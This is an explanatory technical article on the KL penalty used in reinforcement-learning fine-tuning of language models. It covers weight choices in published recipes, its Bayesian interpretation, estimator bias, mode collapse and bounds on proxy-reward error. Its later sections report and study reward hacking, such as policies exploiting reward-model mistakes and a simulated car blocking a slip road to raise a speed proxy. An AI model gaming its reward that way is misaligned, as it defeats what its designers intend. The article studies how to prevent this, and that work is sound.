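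In some experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set the distance directly, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. They chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β throughout training, raising it by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowering it by up to 2% when it was below. The targets were 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for cheerful continuations of a story. A KL divergence of 6 nats is enough to restrict a model to the best one in 400 of the texts it would otherwise write, and 10 nats is enough to restrict it to the best one in 22,000.

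The budget reading guarantees the highest expected reward within the chosen distance, if training finds the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues checked this on a task where they knew the reward function. They sampled many continuations from the reference policy and reweighted them to estimate the best reward at each distance. After their usual two million training texts, the trained policy's reward was still well below that estimate, though longer training largely closed the gap.

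The proof doesn't show that the distance is safe. A policy can stay within its budget and still exploit mistakes in the reward, and the right budget depends on the task. Ten nats spread over a 24-token continuation is about 0.4 nats per token, but over 4,000 tokens it is 0.0025. In practice, people set the limit from experience. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) is typical. The researchers tried starting weights between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run whose final distance from the original model was above 20, because in their experience such runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

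### Weights in published recipes

Recipes for reasoning models, which often train on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly use much smaller weights or none. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001, while TRL, a software library for this kind of training, originally used 0.04 for GRPO. It also lists three later methods that dropped the KL term: DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also omit the term in training.

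| Recipe | KL weight β | Detail or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues (2019), style | Adjusted in training | Targets of 6 and 10 nats |
| Ziegler and colleagues (2019), summaries | 0.1 and 0.03 | Fixed, one value per dataset |
| *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting* (2024) | 0.2 to 0.4 at the start | Adjusted in training, runs above 20 discarded |
| TRL's original setting for GRPO | 0.04 | – |
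| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0.001 | – |
| DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO (2025) | None | Staying close to the reference policy may limit reasoning |
| Lu and colleagues (2026) | None | Common practice |
| Huang and colleagues (2026) | None | Correct answers from the reference policy replace the penalty |
| Jin and colleagues (2026) | None | Code problems |

The values of β are not directly comparable because they apply to rewards on different scales. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to have a standard deviation of 1 over texts from the reference policy. GRPO instead divides by the standard deviation within each group of answers, which is 0.5 if half of them are correct and 0.33 if one in eight is. With a β of 0.001, the penalty for each nat of KL divergence is then equivalent to 0.0005 of a correct answer in the first group and 0.00033 in the second.

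The main reason for dropping the penalty is plausible for problems with checkable answers. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to keep the policy where their learned reward model was still valid, and this protection is less necessary when a program checks the answers. But the theorem does not cover β = 0. If every correct answer earns 1, then every policy that gives only correct answers is optimal, whether it uses many solution methods or one. The objective no longer determines a single policy, so the training procedure affects which one results.

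### What happens when the penalty is stronger

Long training runs of this kind tend to collapse, with accuracy rising at first and then falling. A stronger penalty should help, and two studies tested whether it does.

Lu and colleagues trained small models on about 8,500 mathematics problems. Their main GRPO runs used a penalty weight of β = 0.001. Raising it to 0.04 delayed training collapse, but accuracy was substantially lower. They had more success when they removed the penalty, varied the instructions given with each problem, and rewarded the model for following the requested format. Training then kept improving for more than 2,000 steps, whereas Dr. GRPO and DAPO collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500.

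One of their comparisons also seems to favour β = 0. DAPO, which has no KL term, beat GRPO at β = 0.001 on all three models, by between 1.5 and 5 percentage points averaged over the benchmarks. However, their version of DAPO also has a wider clipping range, so the missing penalty may not be the only cause of the gain. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen using the same benchmarks, so they don't show whether performance later collapsed.

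Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of the penalty better. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model until just before its score on a set of competition problems began to fall. They then continued from that checkpoint with different values of β, using the checkpoint as the reference policy. Without a penalty, the score fell at once. Weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. At β = 1, the score neither fell nor improved. When they instead penalised distance from the original base model, performance deteriorated quickly.

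They blame the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty is large when the policy generates texts that the reference policy would rarely generate, but fairly small when it stops generating texts that the reference policy would often generate. A policy that keeps only a random tenth of the reference policy's solutions has a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats from it, while the divergence in the opposite direction is infinite. In their runs, raising β sharply reduced the divergence in the penalised direction and had much less effect on the other. They therefore add one correct answer from the reference policy to each group of training answers, which rewards the model for keeping solutions it could already produce.

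The usual small weights did not prevent this collapse, but the study doesn't rule out that another weight could. Huang and colleagues tried nothing between 0.1, where the score eventually fell, and 1, where it stopped rising, so that range is the obvious place to look if results are to set the weight. The test set has only 30 problems, although they sampled 32 answers to each.

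## Whether KL-penalised training still performs a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues interpret KL-penalised training as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This interpretation seems to hold even when the KL weight β is chosen by trial, because the formula for the best policy is valid for every positive β. But a real policy may be unable to match that best policy, and the code may follow the gradient of a different objective.

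The claim matters for predicting a trained model's behaviour from the model it started as. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained language model as a predictor and look for safe ways to condition it on observations. They count both prompting and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as forms of conditioning, though they are unsure that this framework is the best one for models trained on human feedback.

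### The evidence that a weight asserts

Suppose we learn that some event E has occurred, and that E has probability P(E | y) if the output is y. Bayes' rule multiplies the reference policy's probability of y by P(E | y) and rescales. The best KL-penalised policy multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales, where r(y) is the reward. The two agree if

r(y)/β = log P(E | y) + constant

so the target is the reference policy conditioned on E only if r/β is the log-likelihood of E, up to a constant.

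If the reward has an upper limit R, one can always construct such an event by drawing an output y from the reference policy and accepting it with probability exp((r(y) − R)/β). The accepted outputs follow the best policy's distribution exactly. But each β gives a different acceptance rule, so choosing β amounts to asserting how strong the evidence is. Fan calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood", which is more careful than "likelihood" because nobody measured the quantity.

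The assertion is easiest to read with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The evidence then favours a passing output over a failing one by a factor of exp(1/β), so 1/β is the log of the evidence ratio. The odds of a pass rise by the same factor. If the reference policy passes 1% of the time, the targets are:

| β | Evidence ratio | Pass rate under the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
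| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% |
| Approaching 0 | Unlimited | Approaching 100% |

If an examiner accepts 99% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, acceptance provides an evidence ratio of 99, which corresponds to a β of about 0.22. If 1% of all answers are correct, half of the accepted answers are correct. Interpreted the same way, a β of 0.001 corresponds to an evidence ratio of about 10⁴³⁴.

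Conditioning on the output passing with certainty would require an infinite ratio. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calls the result of this conditioning the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its failing outputs removed and the probabilities of its passing outputs rescaled. Dymetman proves that the target approaches the filtered model as β goes to zero, and that the total variation distance between them equals the target's failure rate. In the example, this distance is less than half a percentage point at β = 0.1.

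Korbak and colleagues mention a way to define the filtered model without choosing a β, which sets the strength of the evidence. For a chatbot that never swears, one multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by 1 for clean texts and 0 for the others. This is ordinary conditioning.

Dymetman suggests choosing the pass rate and calculating β from it. For a 90% target, β is 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. This is a sensible way to design a policy, but it reverses the order of Bayesian inference, which starts with the strength of the evidence, and the pass rate follows from that. With β fixed at 0.1, if the reference policy passes a question once in a million attempts, the trained policy passes it only 2% of the time.

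### When the policy cannot match the target

A language model writes one token at a time, and removing all failing texts can require coordination across the whole text that the model cannot represent. Dymetman cites work by Lin and others (2021) showing that, even for some simple checks, no model of this kind can match the filtered model. Training then has to settle for another policy in the class, and its choice depends on β. The objective prefers a new policy to an old one if

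(gain in pass rate) − β · (increase in KL divergence from the reference policy)

is positive. As β falls, any gain in pass rate eventually outweighs any increase in the KL divergence. A policy that writes one memorised passing text is easy to represent and passes every time, whereas a varied policy with the same pass rate may be out of reach. Small weights therefore favour a few valid outputs. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

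Suppose, for illustration, that the best varied policy passes 90% of the time at a KL divergence of 3 nats. If the reference policy gives one long passing text a probability of e^−300, a policy that writes only that text has a KL divergence of 300 nats and becomes preferable when β is below about 0.0003. A policy that always uses one method of solution, which the reference policy uses successfully 1% of the time, can have a KL divergence as low as 4.6 nats, so it becomes preferable when β is below about 0.06. As β falls, models should therefore lose variety in their methods long before they repeat one text word for word.

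Dymetman tested the argument on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are valid. In the trained policy, each token depends only on the one before it, so the policy cannot directly match the last token to the first. The sequences are few enough to compute every gradient exactly.

The eight random reference models passed the filter between 25% and 42% of the time. At β = 0.02, the trained policies passed 99.6% of the time on average, but their average entropy was only 0.23 nats, about that of a policy that almost always writes the same sequence. Matching the filtered model would require moving 70% of their probability, compared with only 36% for the closest policies of the same restricted kind that Dymetman could find.

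The restriction explains only part of this collapse. In a restricted policy that always passes, each middle token can go with only one first token, so the policy can cover at most three valid sequences. One such policy writes 000, 111 and 222 in the reference policy's proportions. It passes as often as a policy that writes only 000, but its KL divergence from the reference is smaller, so it scores higher at every positive β. In the run that Dymetman reports in detail, training found roughly this policy at β = 0.2, with 97% of the probability on the three sequences. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone, which scores lower on the objective than the three-sequence policy.

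Gradient ascent must have got stuck. Dymetman reports a similar failure with an unrestricted policy that could have matched the target. Training at small β still collapsed when it started from the reference policy, but starting from the solution at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. So lowering β gradually may preserve some variety, even though the final objective is the same.

Fan describes another way to aim at the same target, which is to sample texts from the reference policy, weight each by exp(r/β), and train the model to imitate them. This minimises KL(target, policy) instead of KL(policy, target), so it penalises the model heavily for dropping texts that the target includes. In Dymetman's toy problem, the best imitation of the filtered model covered its sequences far better but passed the filter only 43% of the time. Both methods approximate the same posterior, but imitation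 produces more incorrect texts, whereas KL-penalised training produces less varied ones.

### Does any positive weight prevent collapse?

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, prove a result that seems to contradict Dymetman's. If the reference policy gives every output nonzero probability, so does the optimal policy at any positive KL weight, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. They conclude that the trained model can't collapse onto a few outputs.

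The proof is correct, but it concerns the distribution that maximises the objective, which a real policy may be unable to represent or reach by training. A positive probability can also be negligible. Juneja and colleagues train with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which also rewards variety, each with a weight of 0.01. At those settings, lowering an output's reward by one point divides its odds under the optimal distribution by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Even the collapsed policies in the toy problem give every sequence some probability, as does any network with an ordinary softmax output.

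For pass/fail rewards, the formula gives a stronger guarantee than the one they prove. Every passing output has the same reward, so the target keeps the reference policy's odds between any two of them for any β. If a policy trained on such a reward loses some correct solutions and keeps others, the cause is the policy class or the training, not the target. This guarantee does not hold for graded rewards. At β = 0.02, a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by 148, so even the exact posterior can be nearly deterministic.

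### Two estimators and two places to put them

The KL divergence between two language models is an average over all possible texts, so code has to estimate it from samples. For each sampled token, let ρ be the reference policy's probability for that token divided by the trained policy's. The two common estimators are

K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The average of ρ over tokens drawn from the trained policy is 1, so both estimators average to the KL divergence. K3 is never negative and often varies less. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and the reference policy gives A a 25% probability while the trained policy gives it 50%. K1 is 0.69 for A and −0.41 for B, while K3 is 0.19 for A and 0.09 for B. Both average 0.14, which is the true divergence.

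An unbiased estimate of a quantity doesn't necessarily give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. If π(y) is the policy's probability for y and k(y) is the estimator, the average is the sum of π(y) · k(y) over all y. The product rule gives the gradient two parts:

sum of π(y) · ∇k(y) + sum of k(y) · ∇π(y)

Putting the estimator k in the loss gives the first part, because the software differentiates k at the sampled tokens. Subtracting k from the reward gives the second part, because the software treats k as a fixed number and changes the probability of the sampled text accordingly.

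For K1, the first part is zero. The reference policy is fixed, so ∇K1 = ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y). Multiplying by π(y) and summing gives the sum of ∇π(y), which is the gradient of the total probability and is zero because the total is always 1. K1 in the loss therefore does not, on average, move the policy towards the reference policy at any β. It only adds noise, and a larger β adds more. K1 in the reward gives the whole gradient.

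The table continues the two-token example and shows how fast each version of the penalty appears to grow as the probability of A rises. Where the number is positive, the penalty pushes that probability back down towards the reference policy's 25%.

| Estimator and place | A at 50% | A at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 1.10 | 3.30 |
| K1 in the reward | 1.10 | 3.30 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
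| K3 in the reward | 0.10 | −3.93 |
| K3 in the loss | 1.00 | 7.22 |

Including K3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference policy. Once the trained policy produces A 90% of the time, B is rare under it but common under the reference policy, so ρ is 7.5 and K3 is large. Each sample of B therefore incurs a large penalty, which trains the policy to produce B even less often.

K3 in the loss pulls in the right direction but follows the gradient of another divergence. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that at each token it follows the gradient of KL(reference, policy), with the arguments reversed. This version is the usual one in GRPO. For an answer one token long, the optimum is then no longer the exponential formula but

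policy(y) = β · reference(y) / (c − r(y))

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. With a 1% starting pass rate, this gives pass rates of 10%, 80% and 90% at β = 1, 0.2 and 0.1, compared with 2.7%, 60% and 99.6% for the Bayesian target.

Longer texts add another error. An early token affects which later tokens the model writes, and so how large the later penalties are. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a penalty in the loss omits this effect. If an opening phrase leads the model into passages that the reference policy would hardly ever write, K3 in the loss penalises the passages but not the choice of opening.

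### What the estimators did in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with a pass/fail reward. They tried β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For each problem the model wrote five answers, and the team scored each answer relative to the average of the other four.

K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, as expected from a penalty that can push in the wrong direction. K1 in the loss made Llama unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at β = 0.05 and unstable at β = 1, but the paper contradicts itself about 0.1. The stable Qwen runs performed much like runs with no penalty, which fits the proof that the average gradient of K1 in the loss is zero.

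Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, but K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient, and at β = 0.1 these versions also beat K3 in the loss.

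Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to the biased gradient, but a stronger penalty could also explain it. In the two-token example at 90%, K3 in the loss pulls more than twice as hard as the true penalty. Smaller values of β gave better scores throughout the main experiments, and in a separate test on predicting the behaviour of code, training with no penalty scored best. A version that penalises more strongly at the same β would therefore score worse even if its gradient had exactly the right direction. Comparing runs that end at the same distance from the reference policy would separate the two explanations.

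A penalty proved more useful when the training answers came from an outdated copy of the policy, as they often do in large training systems to save time. With copies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old and β = 0.005, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept training stable where runs without a penalty became unstable. All four combinations of estimator (K1 or K3) and placement (reward or loss) give a biased gradient here, so the stability does not depend on an exact Bayesian update.

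### Changes to the reward side

The reward term of the objective can also change the effective weight. Yao and colleagues show that, for pass/fail rewards and large groups, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation amounts to maximising 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of the pass rate p. The slope of this function is about 10 at a pass rate of 1% and 2 at a pass rate of 50%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the policy's current pass rate, which has no counterpart in Bayes' rule.

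The effect on the target is large. For one-token answers, a 1% starting pass rate and β = 0.2, the optimum depends on the implementation as follows:

| Reward | KL penalty | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Exact | 60% |
| Unchanged | K3 in the loss | 80% |
| Normalised as in GRPO | Exact, added after normalising | 100% |
| Normalised as in GRPO | K3 in the loss | 96% |

In the third row, the optimum is the filtered model, which the ordinary objective's optimum only approaches as β goes to zero. The arcsine function becomes so steep near a pass rate of 100% that the KL penalty can't keep the policy's pass rate below 100%.

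Subtracting K1 from the reward before normalising causes a different problem. If all the answers in a group pass, their rewards differ only by their KL penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels β, so even a tiny β produces a full-sized training signal. Yao and colleagues found that this setup collapsed on all three of their models. Shah and colleagues' runs with K1 in the reward were stable because their method doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

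Yao and colleagues' own method adds the penalty after normalising and bases each token's penalty on its own log-ratio and the later ones. Their largest model, with 30 billion parameters, solved 96% of MATH500 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 90% with the usual penalty in the loss. Results on the two smaller models were mixed.

The choice of training samples can also change the effective KL weight. When a model rarely succeeds, developers often give it hints or partial solutions so that more of its answers pass. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) analyses what happens if developers do not correct for this. Suppose the hints make every rewarded output α times as frequent. The reward part of the gradient is then multiplied by α while the KL part stays the same, so the effective KL weight falls from β to β/α.

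With α = 2, a nominal β of 0.2 acts like 0.1, which in the running example would raise the target pass rate from 60% to 99.6%. But α can't stay at 2, because once the policy passes 60% of the time, doubling the share of passes would take it above 100%. The effective β therefore rises again as the policy improves.

Kim and Barke simulated the case of a constant factor, using exact gradients and values of α from 1/16 to 64. With α above 1, the objective that training actually optimised kept rising, while the stated objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell. A developer who monitored only the enriched samples could miss this fall.

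Hints usually favour some solutions over others, and then no single effective β exists. In one of Kim and Barke's examples, two correct answers have probabilities of 1% and 4%, which hints change to 10% and 2%. The effective rewards become 10 and 0.5, although the checker gives both answers 1. The target no longer keeps the reference policy's odds between correct answers, so it isn't the filtered model at any β. Reweighting each sample by its original probability would correct this, but the weights can vary so much that training becomes erratic. They also found that enrichment, with or without correction, could help a small model avoid collapsing onto the few problems it could already solve.

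Some training systems periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, which can count the same evidence more than once even when the implementation is correct. If each stage reaches its optimum, two stages multiply the original probabilities by exp(r/β) twice, which gives the target for a KL penalty weight of β/2. After ten such stages at β = 1, the policy reaches the target for β = 0.1.

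### How to tell whether a policy is near its target

A high score says little about whether training has performed the stated update. The formula itself gives a better test, which Yao and colleagues state as a condition on the optimum. For each question, the quantity

r(y) − β · log(policy(y) / reference(y))

should be the same for every answer y. With a 1% starting pass rate and β = 0.2, every passing answer should be 60 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and every failing one 0.40 times as likely. The quantity is then 0.18 in both cases.

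The test needs answers from both policies. A policy that has kept a tenth of its correct solutions can satisfy the test on its own samples, because they don't include the solutions it has lost. Passing answers drawn from the reference policy would reveal the loss, since the trained policy gives the lost solutions far less than 60 times their original probability.

The identity behind the exponential formula also gives the distance to the target:

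KL(policy, target) = (best possible objective − achieved objective) / β

In the same example, the best possible objective is also 0.18, and the target has a KL divergence of 2.1 nats from the reference policy. Suppose a trained policy passes 60% of the time, as the target does, but has a divergence of 4 nats from the reference. Its objective is 0.6 − 0.2 · 4 = −0.2, so the policy is 1.9 nats from the target. The calculation requires the reference policy's pass rate on each question, which takes many samples to estimate if the question is hard.

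An easier test can show that a trained policy has not reached the target. At any positive β, every passing answer is more likely under the target than under the reference policy, so the target should solve each question at least as often as the reference policy does, whether it gets one attempt or a thousand. Dymetman cites several studies in which models trained on checkable answers became better at a single attempt but worse over many, sometimes falling below the model they started from. If a model falls below its starting point on the training questions, it has not reached the target for any positive β. A similar result on new questions is weaker evidence, because the formula for the target applies only to questions that training covered.

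With learned rewards, one can compare the gain in reward with K, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the target's average reward is higher than the reference policy's by s · √(2K). Korbak and colleagues note that Bai and others (2022) found reward rising roughly in line with √K during training, and say that the Bayesian view does not yet explain this. The target's reward also rises in line with √K in the normal case, but a policy is on the target's curve only if its reward rises with the same slope, s√2. The shortfall that Ziegler and colleagues found at their usual training length suggests that the slope often differs.

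## Whether a tuned KL penalty protects against a wrong reward

A policy can match the target of KL-regularised training exactly and still behave badly, because the reward is usually a proxy for what its designers want. A reward model learned from a limited set of human judgements gives some outputs high scores for the wrong reasons, and training makes those outputs more likely. The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this by keeping the policy close to the reference policy, whose outputs the reward model scores fairly accurately.

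*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this failure precisely. A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In one example, a traffic simulator, a few automated cars join a motorway among human drivers. The true reward is higher when the average journey time is shorter, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But under the optimised policy, an automated car stops on the slip road and blocks everyone behind it, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while the blocked cars never arrive.

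### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that uses the chi-squared (χ²) divergence in place of KL. Both divergences depend on the ratio of how often the trained policy does something to how often the reference policy does it. The χ² divergence is the average of this ratio over what the trained policy does, minus one, while KL is the average of the ratio's logarithm. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely therefore counts as 1,000 in the χ² average but only 6.9 in the KL average.

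They compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. For every policy that does nothing the reference policy never does,

(true gain)/s ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and s and σ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The proof rescales both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference policy, and defines the error as the proxy minus r times the true reward. Under the reference policy, the error has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can change the mean error by at most √(1 − r²) times √χ².

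Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy is normally distributed. A policy that keeps only the better-scoring half of the reference policy's behavior has a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.80σ, so its true reward rises by at least (0.80 − 0.60)/0.8, or 0.25 standard deviations. A policy that keeps only the top 1% has a proxy gain of 2.67σ but a χ² of 99, so the bound guarantees only that its true reward falls by no more than 4.1 standard deviations.

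Multiplying the bracket by σ gives an objective for training, which is the proxy reward minus λ√χ² with

λ = σ√(1 − r²)

The reference policy has no gain and no penalty, so it scores zero on this objective. The best policy must therefore have a bound of at least zero, which means it can't be hacking the reward. A larger λ only lowers the objective, so the protection holds for every λ from σ√(1 − r²) upwards. At λ = σ it holds for any positive correlation. But the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

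The usual KL penalty compares only the actions of the trained policy and the reference policy. For any penalty of this kind, at any weight, Laidlaw and colleagues can construct a task in which a policy scores better than the reference on the penalised objective but earns less true reward. Their construction relies on small changes that add up over many steps. Suppose the reference policy leaves a good state with probability 1% at each step and never returns. Raising this to 2% adds only about 0.004 nats per step to the penalty, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it cuts the share of discounted time in the good state from 50% to 34%. A language model that answers a single prompt avoids this problem, because the whole answer counts as one action. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the problem to return once models hold longer conversations or use tools.

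### The weights that worked

They tested penalties in five environments, including the traffic simulator. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out some political drawbacks. In a diabetes simulator, the policy doses insulin, and the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In the fifth environment, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model learns from a 70-million-parameter reward model, and a much larger reward model stands in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best weight for each penalty.

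| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | As for actions | 16.94 |

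Without a penalty, training led to reward hacking in every environment. Including the visited states in the penalty helped most in the diabetes simulator, where slightly smaller doses can lead to very different blood sugar. Replacing KL with χ² then added little there but made a large difference in the tomato grid. The two changes mattered about equally in the traffic and pandemic simulators. The best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the visited states alone.

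These results provide little evidence about the theorem's weight, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not compute λ from r. They tried values from σ down to 0.01σ (0.0001σ for the language model) and reported the one with the highest true reward. Nobody can choose a weight this way when the true reward is unknown. The theorem also allows a weight as low as 0.01σ only if the proxy is almost perfect, since setting σ√(1 − r²) equal to 0.01σ gives r = √(1 − 0.0001), or about 0.99995. A proxy with r = 0.9 needs a λ of at least 0.44σ.

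The figures below are their results at each weight for the χ² penalty on states and actions, in the same units as before.

| Environment | Reference policy | λ = 0.01σ | Best λ | λ = σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −59.11 | −1.15 (at 0.2σ) | −1.85 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −27.16 | −11.17 (at 0.02σ) | −12.20 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −164.0 | −47.6 (at 0.2σ) | −113.3 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 0.53 | 9.17 (at 0.2σ) | 7.99 |

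At a weight of 0.01σ, the trained policy did worse than the reference policy in all four environments. The theorem covers a weight of 0.2σ if r is at least 0.98, and 0.02σ if r is at least 0.9998. At λ = σ, where the protection holds for any proxy, the trained policy beat the reference policy in three environments but did much worse than it in the glucose environment. The theorem rules this out for the optimal policy at that weight, so training probably didn't reach that policy. The algorithm has to estimate χ² with a second network, and the theorem doesn't account for errors in that estimate.

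The language-model experiment is further from the theorem. Its penalty is a multiple of χ² instead of its square root, so the penalty's weight isn't comparable with σ√(1 − r²). Laidlaw and colleagues also put both penalties in the loss. By the same calculation as for K3 in the loss, the KL version follows the gradient of KL(reference, policy), and the χ² version follows that gradient plus half the gradient of χ². The experiment therefore tests what happens when a χ² penalty is added to a KL penalty.

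The addition helped. Five of the nine χ² weights gave a median true reward above the reference policy's, compared with two of the nine KL weights. Even at the best KL weight, one of the five runs hacked the reward. Its answers beat the reference policy's in only 12% of comparisons, compared with 51.5% for the median run. So the KL weight that performs best in a search can still fail to protect an individual run.

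### Checking a finished policy

The bound holds for every policy, whichever weight was used to train it. After training, one can therefore measure the proxy gain and χ², put them into the formula with r, and check whether the right-hand side is positive. Estimating r requires trusted scores for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that r is at least 1 − ε if the proxy's mean squared error on that behaviour is at most ε times the true reward's variance. An ε of 0.1 guarantees an r of at least 0.9. Justifying λ = 0.01σ in this way would require an ε of 0.00005.

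At the distances common in language-model training, this check will rarely succeed, because χ² is at least e^KL − 1. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 and 10 nats. At 6 nats, √χ² is at least 20, so with r = 0.9 the proxy reward would have to rise by at least 8.7σ before the bound guaranteed any gain in the true reward. At 10 nats, it would have to rise by at least 65σ. A policy with a smaller rise may still be better than the reference policy.

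### Errors with heavy tails

Errors in the proxy reward can be very large even when the KL divergence is small. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error and ask how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, as it does for financial returns.

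The proof constructs a bad policy by choosing a high reward t, raising the total probability of outputs with a proxy reward above t to c/t for some constant c, and scaling down the probability of the rest. This raises the average proxy reward by about c or more. If the reference policy exceeds t with probability q, the KL divergence from it is roughly (c/t) · log(c/(tq)). When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

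For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, and let c be 10. At t = 10,000, the new policy raises the average proxy reward by at least c with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence is 0.0003 nats. Since c can be any number, the proxy reward minus β · KL has no maximum at any β. If the true utility has a light tail, its average barely changes when the KL divergence is this small, so the policy can raise the average proxy reward by any amount with almost no gain in utility.

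Kwa and colleagues add that training might not find these policies. It might instead make both the proxy reward and the KL divergence large, possibly with some gain in true reward. Capping the reward also removes the problem in its pure form, but it can create a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as a trader's profits are.

A χ² penalty would catch the example above, since χ² is about a million at t = 10,000. But Laidlaw and colleagues' bound requires a finite σ, and σ isn't finite for a heavier tail such as 1/t^1.5.

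The outcome is much better if the utility and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average utility under the best policy then grows without limit as β falls to zero. For instance, if both are standard normal, the best policy raises the average of each by 1/β, so half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. However, the penalty provides no protection here, because a smaller β always gives a higher average utility.

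The error's independence from the utility matters as much as its tails. Suppose the utility is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the utility is between −1 and 1 and is always zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors. As the cutoff for proxy scores rises, the average utility of the outputs above it returns to zero.

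To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

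This is decent evidence against extreme tails in those two models, but it is limited. A sample of 16,000 texts provides little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, and a budget of 10 nats is enough to select the best one in 22,000. Kwa and colleagues also note that Gao and others (2023) found that true reward fell under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility are not independent in real reward models, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked.

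### Learning from fixed preference data

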